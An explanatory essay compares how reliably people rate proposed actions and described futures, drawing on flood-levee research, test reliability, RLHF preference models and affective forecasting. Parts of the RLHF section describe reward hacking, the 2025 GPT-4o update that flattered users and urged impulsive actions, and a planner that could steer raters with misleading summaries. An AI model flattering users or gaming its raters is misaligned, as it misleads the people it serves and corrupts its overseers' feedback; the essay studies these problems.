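# How reliably people judge proposed actions and the futures they lead to

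## The three things a person can be asked to judge, and what reliable means

People can evaluate a plan before anyone carries it out by judging either the action itself or the state of the world they expect it to produce. The two judgments often agree, but people make them from different information and can get one right and the other wrong. Psychologists and economists have long asked questions like which judgment is steadier, more accurate and harder to manipulate. The answer now matters to computer science as well, because developers train AI systems on people's ratings.

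Suppose a river town uses an AI planner to draft its flood policy. The planner can ask each resident to rate, from 1 to 10, a proposal to raise the levee (the earth bank that keeps the river out) by a metre this year. Or it can write two accounts of the town in 2060 and ask the residents to rate those. In one, the levee is a metre higher, the town has grown by a third, and new streets run up to the foot of the bank. In the other, the levee is still at its old height, the town is smaller, and its lowest streets have become a meadow that floods most winters.

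A resident who rates the step has to work out for herself where it leads, which is harder than it looks with levees. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) describes the levee effect, in which people believe a levee has removed the danger entirely and build behind it, so a flood too big for the levee does more damage. In the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh, new levees drew in numerous settlers after 1964, according to *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the top, and the flooding killed about 6,000 people. Levees also raise the water for people living nearby and so pass flood risk on to them, as UC Davis reported in an account of modelling in the American Midwest. A resident can see little of this in the words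 "raise the levee by a metre". The accounts of 2060 can describe these effects, but then she depends on the planner having forecast them correctly and chosen to mention them.

### Proposed actions, described futures and observed outcomes

The metre of levee is a proposed action, a step nobody has taken yet. Each account of 2060 is a described future, a report on a state of the world that does not yet exist when the report is rated. Much of the relevant research deals with a third thing, the observed outcome, which has already happened and which a person can inspect. In the town, that would be the high-water mark on the school wall the morning after a flood, or the final bill for the earthworks.

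The distinction is easy to lose because psychologists and management researchers often use "outcome" to mean an observed one. In experiments on outcome bias, where people rate a decision by how it turned out even though the result was partly luck, participants learn the result before they rate, so they don't have to imagine it. A resident standing in a flooded street can look around, ask her neighbours and notice things nobody thought to point out. If she were reading about 2060 instead, she would have only a page of text, and would have to fill in whatever it omitted or leave it blank. Studies of observed outcomes can therefore show how people weigh a result once they have it in front of them, but they are much weaker evidence of how well people would judge the same result from a description, decades early.

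### Four meanings of "reliable"

In everyday speech, a reliable judgment is one that other people can depend on. Researchers split reliability into several properties, and a judgment can have one without the others.

Stability is the extent to which the same person gives the same judgment of the same case at another time. Brysbaert (2024), in *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, calls the corresponding property of a test its test-retest reliability, and the usual measure is a correlation between the two sets of scores. Suppose one resident rates five proposals in March and rates them again three weeks later:

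| Proposal | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee by a metre | 8 | 8 |
| Dredge the channel | 6 | 5 |
| Build a pumping station | 5 | 6 |
| Plant woodland upstream | 4 | 3 |
| Buy out the lowest street | 2 | 3 |

Both columns average 5. Subtracting 5 from every rating, multiplying the two results in each row and adding the products gives 9 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 6 = 17. The squared deviations sum to 20 for March and 18 for April. The correlation is therefore 17 / √(20 × 18), or about 0.90, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between the columns and 0 would mean none. *Brief International Cognitive Assessment for MS (BICAMS)*, a set of standards for testing patients with multiple sclerosis, treats values above 0.70 as adequate and above 0.80 as good, usually with one to three weeks between sessions. Those thresholds come from comparing patients with one another, so they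 are only a loose guide for one woman's ratings of five proposals. A lower correlation would not necessarily mean she had been careless, since she might have changed her mind after reading the engineers' report between the two sessions.

The correlation also doesn't show whether her ratings rose or fell overall. If she had added two points to every April rating, the correlation would still be 0.90, though her average would have gone from 5 to 7. *Reliability and validity of four cognitive interpretation bias measures* distinguishes whether scores keep their order across sessions from whether they keep their level. The shift wouldn't matter to a town that picks only the top-rated proposal, but a town that builds everything rated above 6 would build one project in March and three in April.

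Agreement between raters concerns different people judging the same case. The raw percentage of matching verdicts overstates it, because two people who approve of nearly everything will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. Let two residents each approve or reject 100 proposals. They both approve 60 and both reject 15; the first resident alone approves another 15, and the second alone approves the last 10. They match on 75 out of 100. But the first approves 75% of the time and the second 70%, so if they had chosen independently at those rates they would have matched on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60 of the cases. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

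κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

On a widely used scale, that counts as "fair", which is much less impressive than 75%. But kappa also depends on how often the residents approve proposals. If both had approved the same 90 proposals and disagreed on the other ten, with each approving five, they would have matched on 90% of the cases. Kappa would still have been slightly below zero, because the expected agreement by chance would be 90.5%. This makes it hard to compare kappas from collections with very different shares of good and bad proposals.

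A judgment is indifferent to wording and order if it stays the same when only the presentation changes. For example, a 1% chance of flooding in any year is the same risk as a roughly 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). If half the residents, chosen at random, read "1% a year" and the other half read "26% over your mortgage", any systematic gap between their ratings of the levee comes from the wording. The same design can test order, with half reading about the larger town first and half about the water meadow first. The size of the gap measures how easily the judgments can be manipulated, which matters more here than in an ordinary opinion poll because the planner whose proposals are being rated also writes the text.

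Validity is the match between a judgment and some benchmark outside it. Brysbaert gives the example of a test in which people copy out a printed text by hand. A researcher could standardise it and score it reliably, but it would be useless as a test of intelligence. Stability does set an upper limit on validity. When errors are random and independent from one session to the next, ratings with a test-retest correlation of 0.49 cannot correlate more than 0.70 (the square root of 0.49) with any benchmark.

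Choosing a benchmark is difficult. For the metre of levee, the town can eventually compare the ratings with water levels, repair bills and house prices, allowing for luck in the weather. For the accounts of 2060, it could wait and ask the people who live there then. But people who grew up behind a high bank may approve of it because they know nothing else, and those who would have preferred the meadow may have left. Another possible benchmark is what today's residents would endorse with more time and better information. The two benchmarks can conflict, and no experiment can determine which should count. Brysbaert, following the test theorist Kane, argues that the evidence a test needs depends on its use, so a test that controls access to education needs stronger evidence than one for low-stakes research. By that standard, ratings that guide a town's planner for years need stronger evidence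 than ratings that gauge the mood at a public meeting.

### Stable, shared and still wrong

Students' end-of-course ratings of their teachers seem to be stable but may not be a valid measure of learning. *A literature review of the research on students' evaluation of teaching* reports that the traditional view of these ratings as highly reliable still stands. The best evidence on whether they track learning comes from courses with many parallel sections, where different teachers prepare students for a common final exam and researchers can check whether the higher-rated teachers' students do better. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* reports that the average correlation in several meta-analyses ranges from 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.43. *Student evaluations of teaching* attributes the older, higher figures to small-study bias and other flaws in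 method, and reports no significant correlation across 97 multi-section studies.

According to the literature review, the mainstream view is that student ratings are valid on the whole, and they may well be a valid measure of whether students enjoyed the course. But even by the most favourable estimate, they account for only about 18% of the variation in learning. A dean who ranks teachers by these scores could get much the same ranking two years running and be wrong about who taught best both times. The students were also rating a course they had just taken, and judging an outcome they had already observed ought to be the easy case.

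People can also share a mistake. Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed a new housing development in Stockton, California, much of it below sea level and all of it behind a levee. Of the 114 households that gave usable answers, 59% called their flood risk low and another 6% said they had none. "Low" is vague, but the respondents also thought a flood about as likely as a house fire. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of a fire is about 4%, compared with 26% for a flood larger than the levee's design limit. Most respondents had a university degree, but federal insurance rules put their land outside the official floodplain, so nobody had to tell them about the risk. Fewer than a quarter of the households responded, and Ludy and Kondolf asked them only once, so the survey cannot establish how stable the belief was. It measured an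 estimate of risk rather than a rating of a proposal. Still, residents would bring that estimate to any question about raising the levee another metre, and a planner that took their agreement for accuracy would share their mistake.

### How ratings train AI systems

The standard method for turning human judgments into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay out the steps. A language model first learns to imitate good answers written by people. It then produces several answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better of two. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

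P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers the first is 50%. If the first leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Some versions multiply the score difference by a number that reflects each evaluator's consistency. With a multiplier of a quarter, the same two-point lead gives 62%. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing its earlier behaviour too much.

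The evaluator does not have to be human. Liu and colleagues also describe training in which another AI model makes the comparisons, and training in which an automatic checker tests whether code runs or a sum is correct. The checker works because it can inspect an observed outcome, and no such outcome exists yet for the town in 2060.

Errors in the ratings do not simply average out, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, and some answers score highest because the reward model overrates them. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for high scores without a matching rise in what people wanted. A reward model can predict the existing ratings well and still fail on the unusual answers that training later produces.

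An OpenAI update in 2025 shows why it matters what people are asked to rate. The company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the clicks as one thing that probably weakened the main reward signal, but does not blame them alone, since the update combined several changes. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of advice when they read it, usually before they find out whether it was any good. In its first statement on the episode, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

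The town's planner would face the same pressure. If it were trained on ratings of steps, it would learn to propose steps that appeal to residents on the day they vote. If it were trained on ratings of written futures, it would learn to aim for futures that read well, or just to write more appealing descriptions. The choice between the two kinds of rating became practical in 2014, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that asking which action people most approve of may be more robust than asking which outcome they want. Whether he is right depends partly on how well people make each judgment, and most of the evidence comes from researchers who studied one or the other for their own purposes.

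## How errors enter a judgment of an action and a judgment of an outcome

A resident who rates the levee proposal has to predict what it would lead to and then judge how good or bad that would be, while one who rates an account of 2060 only has to do the second. It isn't obvious how the rating of the proposal could be more reliable, as Christiano suggests.

In decision theory, the value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each one is:

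V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

Here p(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and v(o) is how good that outcome is. The resident has only her own estimates, p̂ and v̂, so her rating is off by

Σ p̂v̂ − Σ pv = Σ (p̂ − p)v + Σ p̂(v̂ − v)

The first sum on the right is her forecasting error. The second is her valuing error, weighted by the probabilities she believes in. Suppose only two things can happen to the town in the 30 years after it raises the levee, and let the "true" values stand for whichever benchmark the town has settled on:

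| Outcome | True probability | Her probability | True value | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river stays behind the levee | 0.80 | 0.95 | 80 | 90 |
| A flood goes over the top | 0.20 | 0.05 | −100 | −60 |

The proposal is worth 0.80 × 80 − 0.20 × 100 = 44, but she estimates it at 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 60 = 82.5. Of the 38.5 points by which she overrates it, 27 come from errors in her probabilities and 11.5 from errors in how she values the outcomes. She thinks a flood would be 40 points less bad than it would be, but that mistake adds only 2 points because she gives a flood a 5% chance. If an engineer persuaded her of the right probabilities, the same mistake would add 8 points.

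Anyone who judges an action by its consequences must forecast those consequences and value them, whereas the reader of a described future only has to value it. (Mistakes in predicting how life in 2060 would feel count as valuing errors, so they affect both judgments.) The inheritance argument is that a judgment of an action inherits the errors in judging its outcomes and adds forecasting errors, so it should be the less reliable of the two. If valuing errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 8, and the two are uncorrelated, ratings of the action have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10.

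The argument is plausible, but its conclusion isn't guaranteed. A resident who expects too few floods and dreads them too much may end up near the right answer because the two errors offset each other. Her errors in valuing outcomes can also shrink when she averages over many outcomes, provided she doesn't make the same mistake about all of them.

A resident who rates futures does only part of the work. The town can only choose actions, such as raising the levee, so before it can use her ratings, somebody has to estimate which actions lead to which future. The planner then makes the forecasting errors instead of the resident, and the decision improves only if the planner forecasts better than she does.

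*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But such a rule needs a measurable result, a set of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. A planner forecasting one town's next few decades has little of that.

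### Comparing two options can cancel shared errors

People often judge a proposal against an alternative, and a comparison can be more accurate than either of the judgments in it. If the resident's errors about two options each have spread σ, and the errors correlate at ρ, then the error in the difference between them has a spread of

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the error for each option has a spread of 10 and the two errors are uncorrelated, the error in the difference has a spread of 14.1. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 4.5. Errors might well correlate that strongly if she were comparing a levee one metre higher with a levee 80 centimetres higher, because any mistake about the river, the rainfall or the pace of building would affect both estimates.

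Judgments of two described worlds also share some error. A resident who dislikes change may rate every account of 2060 too low. But the larger town and the water meadow differ in housing, jobs, wildlife and risk, and if she misjudges life beside a meadow, she won't repeat that mistake about a town without one. If her errors about the two worlds each have a spread of 6 and are uncorrelated, the error in her comparison has a spread of 8.5. On these numbers, comparing the two actions is more accurate than comparing the two worlds whenever the errors about the actions have a correlation above 0.64, even though each action is harder to judge alone.

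The inheritance argument can therefore fail for comparisons. However, errors cancel because the options are similar, whether they are actions or outcomes. If the planner wrote two accounts of 2060 that differed only in the height of the bank, errors about those would cancel too. A resident who compares raising the levee with buying out the lowest street needs two forecasts about different people, so much less of her error will cancel. If the town picks the proposal she rates highest from a long and varied list, it will tend to pick one that she overrates.

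Similar options usually differ little in real value, which offsets some of the gain from the smaller error spread. If the higher levee is really 2 points better than the slightly lower one, and the errors are bell-shaped with a spread of 4.5, she picks the better option about 67% of the time. If two quite different proposals are 20 points apart, she picks the better one about 92% of the time, even though the error spread is 14.1.

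An error that affects two options equally cancels out when they are compared, but it can still do harm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that loses a point for every step it takes towards a goal. If the agent gained a point per step instead, every comparison between two routes of equal length would come out the same, because both totals would rise by the same amount. But the agent's best behaviour would then be to avoid the goal and collect points for ever. For the same reason, a town whose residents overrate every building project equally could rank the projects correctly and still build too many.

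### Learned rules can replace the forecast

The inheritance argument assumes that people judge actions by thinking through their consequences, but they often don't. In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) distinguishes outcome-based evaluation, which considers what an action would lead to, from action-based evaluation, which assigns a value to the action itself. He takes the distinction from two families of learning algorithms.

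An outcome-based learner builds a model of where each action leads and searches it for the best sequence of actions. It can change its plans as soon as the goal changes, but the search grows quickly with the number of options. Cushman compares choosing a mortgage, which depends on a few numbers, with choosing a house, which depends on far too many things.

An action-based learner stores a single value for each action in each situation. If the stored value is 1.3 and the action yields a reward of 2.0, the learner moves the value part of the way, say to 1.5. Once an action has a high value, the learner also raises the value of the action that led to it, and so on back to the start. Eventually the learner can choose well by looking up a few stored values, without predicting anything.

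People appear to use both methods. In one experiment that Cushman describes, participants pretended to commit violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Although they knew nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar harmless movement. In a later series of studies, people who hated the idea of pretend violence, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, were more likely to condemn harming one person to save several, even when the questions were asked two years apart. How upset they were by harm itself, such as a footballer breaking a leg, predicted their verdicts weakly at best. The studies show that people can judge an action without considering its consequences, but not whether those judgments are good.

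People's judgments of actions can be very good when experience has taught them what those actions are likely to lead to. Kahneman and Klein describe fire commanders who usually considered only one course of action, ran through it in their heads and went ahead unless they spotted a flaw. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

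Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one known for exposing experts' mistakes and the other for admiring their skill, but they agreed on when to trust experts' intuitions. The environment has to contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person needs long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

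A levee meets few of those conditions. A town may build one only once in a generation, and most of the feedback is misleading. At a 1% annual risk, there is a 74% chance that someone who has lived behind the levee for 30 years has never seen a flood beyond its design limit, so every winter has made building there seem safe to her. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then checked his hunches by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

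People may keep following a sound rule after the reason for it no longer holds. Cushman describes a standard experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it loses interest in eating and puts it back by the lever. Under some conditions, the rat starts pressing again. Similarly, a town that has always responded to floods by raising the bank might keep doing so after the channel or the climate has changed.

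The problem is worst for unfamiliar actions with distant effects, because nobody has had the chance to learn a rule for them, yet an answer still comes to mind. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. They have answered the easier question of how impressive her reading was, and their answer feels no different from real knowledge. Experts also do this when a question falls outside the part of their work that gives them feedback. For example, an engineer who knows a great deal about seepage through earth banks may have no special insight into how many people will move onto the land behind the banks.

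For such actions, the resident does have to forecast, and will probably do it badly, as the inheritance argument assumes. But the planner's accounts of 2060 also depend on forecasts. Kahneman and Klein point to a 15-year study in which highly trained experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and they conclude that such prediction is impossible. Floods are more regular than politics, but the number of people a flood would reach depends on how the town grows over several decades, and that growth looks more like the political case.

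### A description leaves almost everything out

A great many different towns would fit the page of text that the resident reads about 2060. If v̄(d) is the average value of all the futures that fit description d, her error about the future the planner actually has in mind is

v̂(d) − v(o) = [v̂(d) − v̄(d)] + [v̄(d) − v(o)]

The first bracket is the reader's error in valuing what she reads. The second is the error caused by what the writer left out. Suppose the futures that match the account of the larger town are worth 60 points on average, but the one in the planner's forecast is worth 30 because half the new streets have no way out in a flood. The account doesn't mention this, so every reader starts 30 points too high. Asking a thousand residents instead of ten wouldn't reduce this error.

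The inheritance argument assumes that the reader judges the outcome itself rather than a description of it, so it leaves out this error. The writer also has control over the error, because what comes to mind when people make a judgment depends heavily on what they have just read. In Kahneman and Klein's example, one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another is asked the same about $30,000, and both then estimate the average price. They would expect the estimates to differ by about $35,000, because the high figure brings Mercedes to mind and the low one Volkswagen. An account of 2060 that opens with children on a riverside path could influence what comes to the reader's mind in much the same way.

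A smooth account may also make readers overconfident. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends more on the internal consistency of the information than on its quality, so weak evidence that repeats itself can be very convincing. They were writing about judgment in general, so applying this to descriptions of the future is an inference.

The proposal "raise the levee by a metre" leaves out even more than the planner's page about 2060 does. The resident fills the gaps from what she knows of the town, and she can walk along the bank or ask a neighbour who remembers the last flood. For a familiar step, that may well be better information than the planner's page. If the proposal were for a type of barrier that no town had ever built, she would have nothing to fill the gaps with, and even a selective account of the results could help her.

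A person might judge a plan best by considering both the proposed action and a description of the future it leads to. In Klein's "premortem", a project team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. People can produce more criticisms of a plan when they are told that an outcome is certain. The team is still judging a proposed action, but the description of a deliberately bad future helps it do so.

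### What people rate when they compare clips of behaviour

Machine-learning researchers have tested a similar distinction, often by having raters compare short clips of a simulated vehicle or robot. A clip shows steps already taken, so it is neither a proposed action nor a described future. But it may end before the consequences occur, so the rater can either count only what happened on screen or consider what the behaviour was likely to lead to.

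Most researchers had assumed that raters count what happened on screen. Give each step a reward r, and let R be the sum of the rewards in a clip, also called its partial return. The summed-reward model uses the same curve that turns reward-model scores into choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge the quality of the decisions instead. Write V*(s) for the total reward to expect from situation s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and Q*(s, a) for the total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the action's advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a clip is the negative of its summed advantage, and raters should prefer the clip with less of it:

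regret = −Σ A*(s, a)

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret_B − regret_A))

Where chance plays no part, the regret of a clip reduces to V*(start) − (R + V*(end)).

Their example compares two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but swerves and only scrapes the wall. If a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash −100, and the first car can no longer stop by the end of its clip, the summed reward is 0 for the first clip and −5 for the second. The summed-reward model therefore gives the first clip a 99% chance of being preferred. But the first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the second clip, a scrape was the best possible outcome from the start, so the regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, and the regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer that clip.

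A rater who follows the regret model has to forecast, because the clip doesn't show the crash, but her choices can contain information that a ranking of results lacks. Knox and colleagues imagine a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Everyone ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so someone who consistently prefers the better decision reveals whether the prize is more or less than 10. Similarly, if a town only had its residents rank the accounts of 2060, it couldn't tell from the rankings whether a chance at the best was worth risking the worst.

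To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost 1 point for each square of ordinary road and 2 for each square of brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

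They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. Random guessing scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for a person's actual choice. The regret model predicted people's choices best, but it left much of their behavior unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

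This is moderate evidence that people look beyond what a clip shows and rate where the behaviour leads. It doesn't show that they rate decisions rather than results, because the van always went where it was steered, so luck never separated a good decision from a good result. The game was also small, and participants had practised it with immediate feedback, conditions close to those in which Kahneman and Klein would expect skill to develop.

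Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, showed that if raters judge by regret while the training algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward, the algorithm learns an approximation of the advantage instead of the reward. If it learned the advantage exactly, the mistake would be harmless because the best actions would stay the same, but errors in the approximation may change which actions rank highest.

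A rater's forecast can also be wrong. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model a rater whose choice depends on the reward in the clip plus her own estimate of what will follow, however mistaken. They prove that if people choose this way, their goals can be recovered separately from their beliefs for a very general class of preferences. In principle, a system could then learn what people value from their judgments of behaviour and get its forecasts elsewhere.

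### Changing what raters respond to

The way people rate clips can change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of delivery game and tried to get people to choose clips according to one preference model or the other. They displayed each clip's summed reward or regret beside it, taught people to calculate that figure, or reworded the question. The table gives the share of people's choices that matched the clip each model predicted they would prefer, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

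| What the researchers changed | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to use the figure | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, tested it in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the figure had a large effect, although nobody told participants to use it. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no clear difference, and neither did teaching regret in one game and testing it in another. The researchers suspect that computing regret and then learning a second game tired participants. The control groups in those two experiments were also already fairly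 close to the regret model, which left less room to move them closer.

People also seemed more comfortable with regret. In the same-game teaching experiment, those who had learned to use regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 for those taught summed reward. Using regret was easier than it sounds because both clips in a pair began from the same square, so the value of the starting position cancelled and participants never had to estimate it.

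The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The statistical tests also counted several hundred individual choices instead of the few people who made them, so the results are probably less certain than they look. In most language model training, people compare single replies, and for those comparisons the two models make largely the same predictions.

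Even so, the participants had all learned the same rewards, and only the way they turned those rewards into a choice changed. Their ratings were therefore easy to manipulate, and a developer could use this to collect ratings that suit a training algorithm. The experiments displayed only correct figures, so they didn't test the effect of a misleading one, but a planner that writes its own summaries could supply one. Anyone who compares ratings of actions with ratings of outcomes also has to account for the wording of the question, because people asked "Which do you prefer?" have to decide for themselves whether they are rating the action or the outcome.

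In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced luck by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a sensible decision could end badly. One group answered the question about better decision-making. Another said which path they would prefer to start with, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly moved choices towards its intended model, though the question about which path to start with unintentionally made choices fit the regret model significantly better. With ten people in each group, it remains unclear whether raters who can see both the decision and the luck give more weight to the decision.

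## Predicting how a future state will feel

When the resident who reads about the water meadow tries to imagine living there, she is forecasting her own feelings, even though she doesn't have to forecast the floods of 2060. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, and they have compared thousands of people's predictions with what people later felt. Their results are the most direct evidence on the valuing errors described in the last section.

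### How the studies work

In a typical study, "forecasters" predict how they would feel if something happened and "experiencers" report how they feel once it has. Sometimes the same people do both. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes a simulated dating game in which college students competed for a hypothetical date. The researchers decided at random who won. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning than after losing, and the winners were happier on average, but forecasters exaggerated how good or bad they would feel. In one version, the researchers offered a herbal drug that supposedly lifted people's moods. Forecasters asked for a larger dose, to take if they lost, than actual losers chose.

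Wilson and Gilbert call this exaggeration the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate the lasting effect of future events on one's emotions. They deliberately kept the term broad enough to cover errors about both how strong a feeling will be at first and how long it will last. Suppose a resident expects a flood to cut her happiness from 7 to 2, with a recovery to 4 after a year, and a researcher finds her at 6 when the year is up. From that measurement alone, the researcher can't tell whether she was right about the first week and wrong about the recovery, or whether the flood never upset her as much as she expected.

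People can usually predict whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they can predict the wrong emotion when a situation is complicated. In one study that Wilson and Gilbert describe, women predicted that sexually harassing questions in a job interview would make them angry, but when an interviewer asked such questions, the women mostly felt afraid. Forecasts of more distant events may also be simpler. People who described a good day tomorrow included some trouble, such as a chemistry test, while people who described a good day a year away left the trouble out. A description of life in 2060 is likely to leave out such troubles too.

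### Why feelings fall short of the forecast

One proposed cause is focalism, the tendency to underestimate how much other events will occupy one's thoughts and feelings (Wilson and Gilbert, *Affective Forecasting*, 2005). College football fans, for example, expected a win or loss to affect their happiness more than it did, partly because they expected to think about the game more than they did. When researchers first had fans think through what else they would be doing in the following days, the exaggeration shrank but didn't disappear. An account of 2060 can lead readers to make the same mistake because it focuses their attention on the levee or the meadow, while someone living there would spend most days thinking about things like work and dinner.

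People also overlook their own ability to cope. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) call the mental processes that soften bad feelings the "psychological immune system". In *Immune Neglect*, they argue from six studies that people overestimate how long distress will last because they are generally unaware of these processes. Someone who loses a house may later find reasons to prefer her new one, but she is unlikely to expect this beforehand.

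A third cause is a person's mood when she makes the forecast. According to Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, people imagine an event, feel a small reaction to it, and base their prediction on that reaction and their present circumstances. A resident with wet carpets may therefore dread the meadow more than she would in a dry August. Focalism and neglect of coping usually make forecasts too extreme, whereas a passing mood can shift them in either direction. It could also lead the same resident to rate the same page differently a month later.

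### The dispute over what the studies measured

In most studies, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Once it has happened, researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people misread the first question. A voter who has just pictured her candidate losing may take "How happy will you be?" to mean "How happy will you be about that?"

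They tested this on 394 students who favoured one of the candidates in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Their predictions were almost the same whether the question was about happiness in general or about the result. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters averaged 7.4 and 7.5, and John McCain's supporters 3.0 and 3.1. After the election, the wording mattered a great deal. Students who reported their general happiness were less elated or less miserable than they had predicted. When students reported how they felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had expected and Obama's were slightly happier.

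People's forecasts of how they would feel about the result correlated at 0.89 with the feelings they reported, compared with 0.30 for general happiness. The higher figure overstates their accuracy because it combines both candidates' supporters, and it was easy to predict that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's supporters would be.

A further experiment supported the idea that people misread the general question. At least three-quarters of another group of students who answered it said they had taken it to be about the election. The researchers then tried to prevent this misreading among students awaiting an exam grade by first asking how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grades disappointed them, predicted and actual general happiness differed by 1.9 points with the usual wording and 0.6 points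 with the clearer version.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies and measured, in standard deviations, how much people overestimated their future feelings. The average was 0.80 when people reported their general feelings after a delay. When they reported their feelings about the event itself, the average was 0.37 after a delay and about zero straight away.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis omitted contrary studies, misclassified and miscoded others, and combined conditions designed to produce opposite effects. In their recalculation, people did overestimate their feelings about events by about half a standard deviation, both immediately and after a delay. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that each of those averages came from only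 seven studies, and that the error for general mood was still larger even if the recoding was accepted.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as "straight away", so they ran another experiment. People who had read a summary of a news story about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full story, and averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the full story averaged 4.3 immediately afterwards, 3.4 if they first answered questions about how well it was written, and 2.9 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. When a feeling fades this fast, a forecast of it can look accurate or badly wrong depending on when the researcher asks people how they feel.

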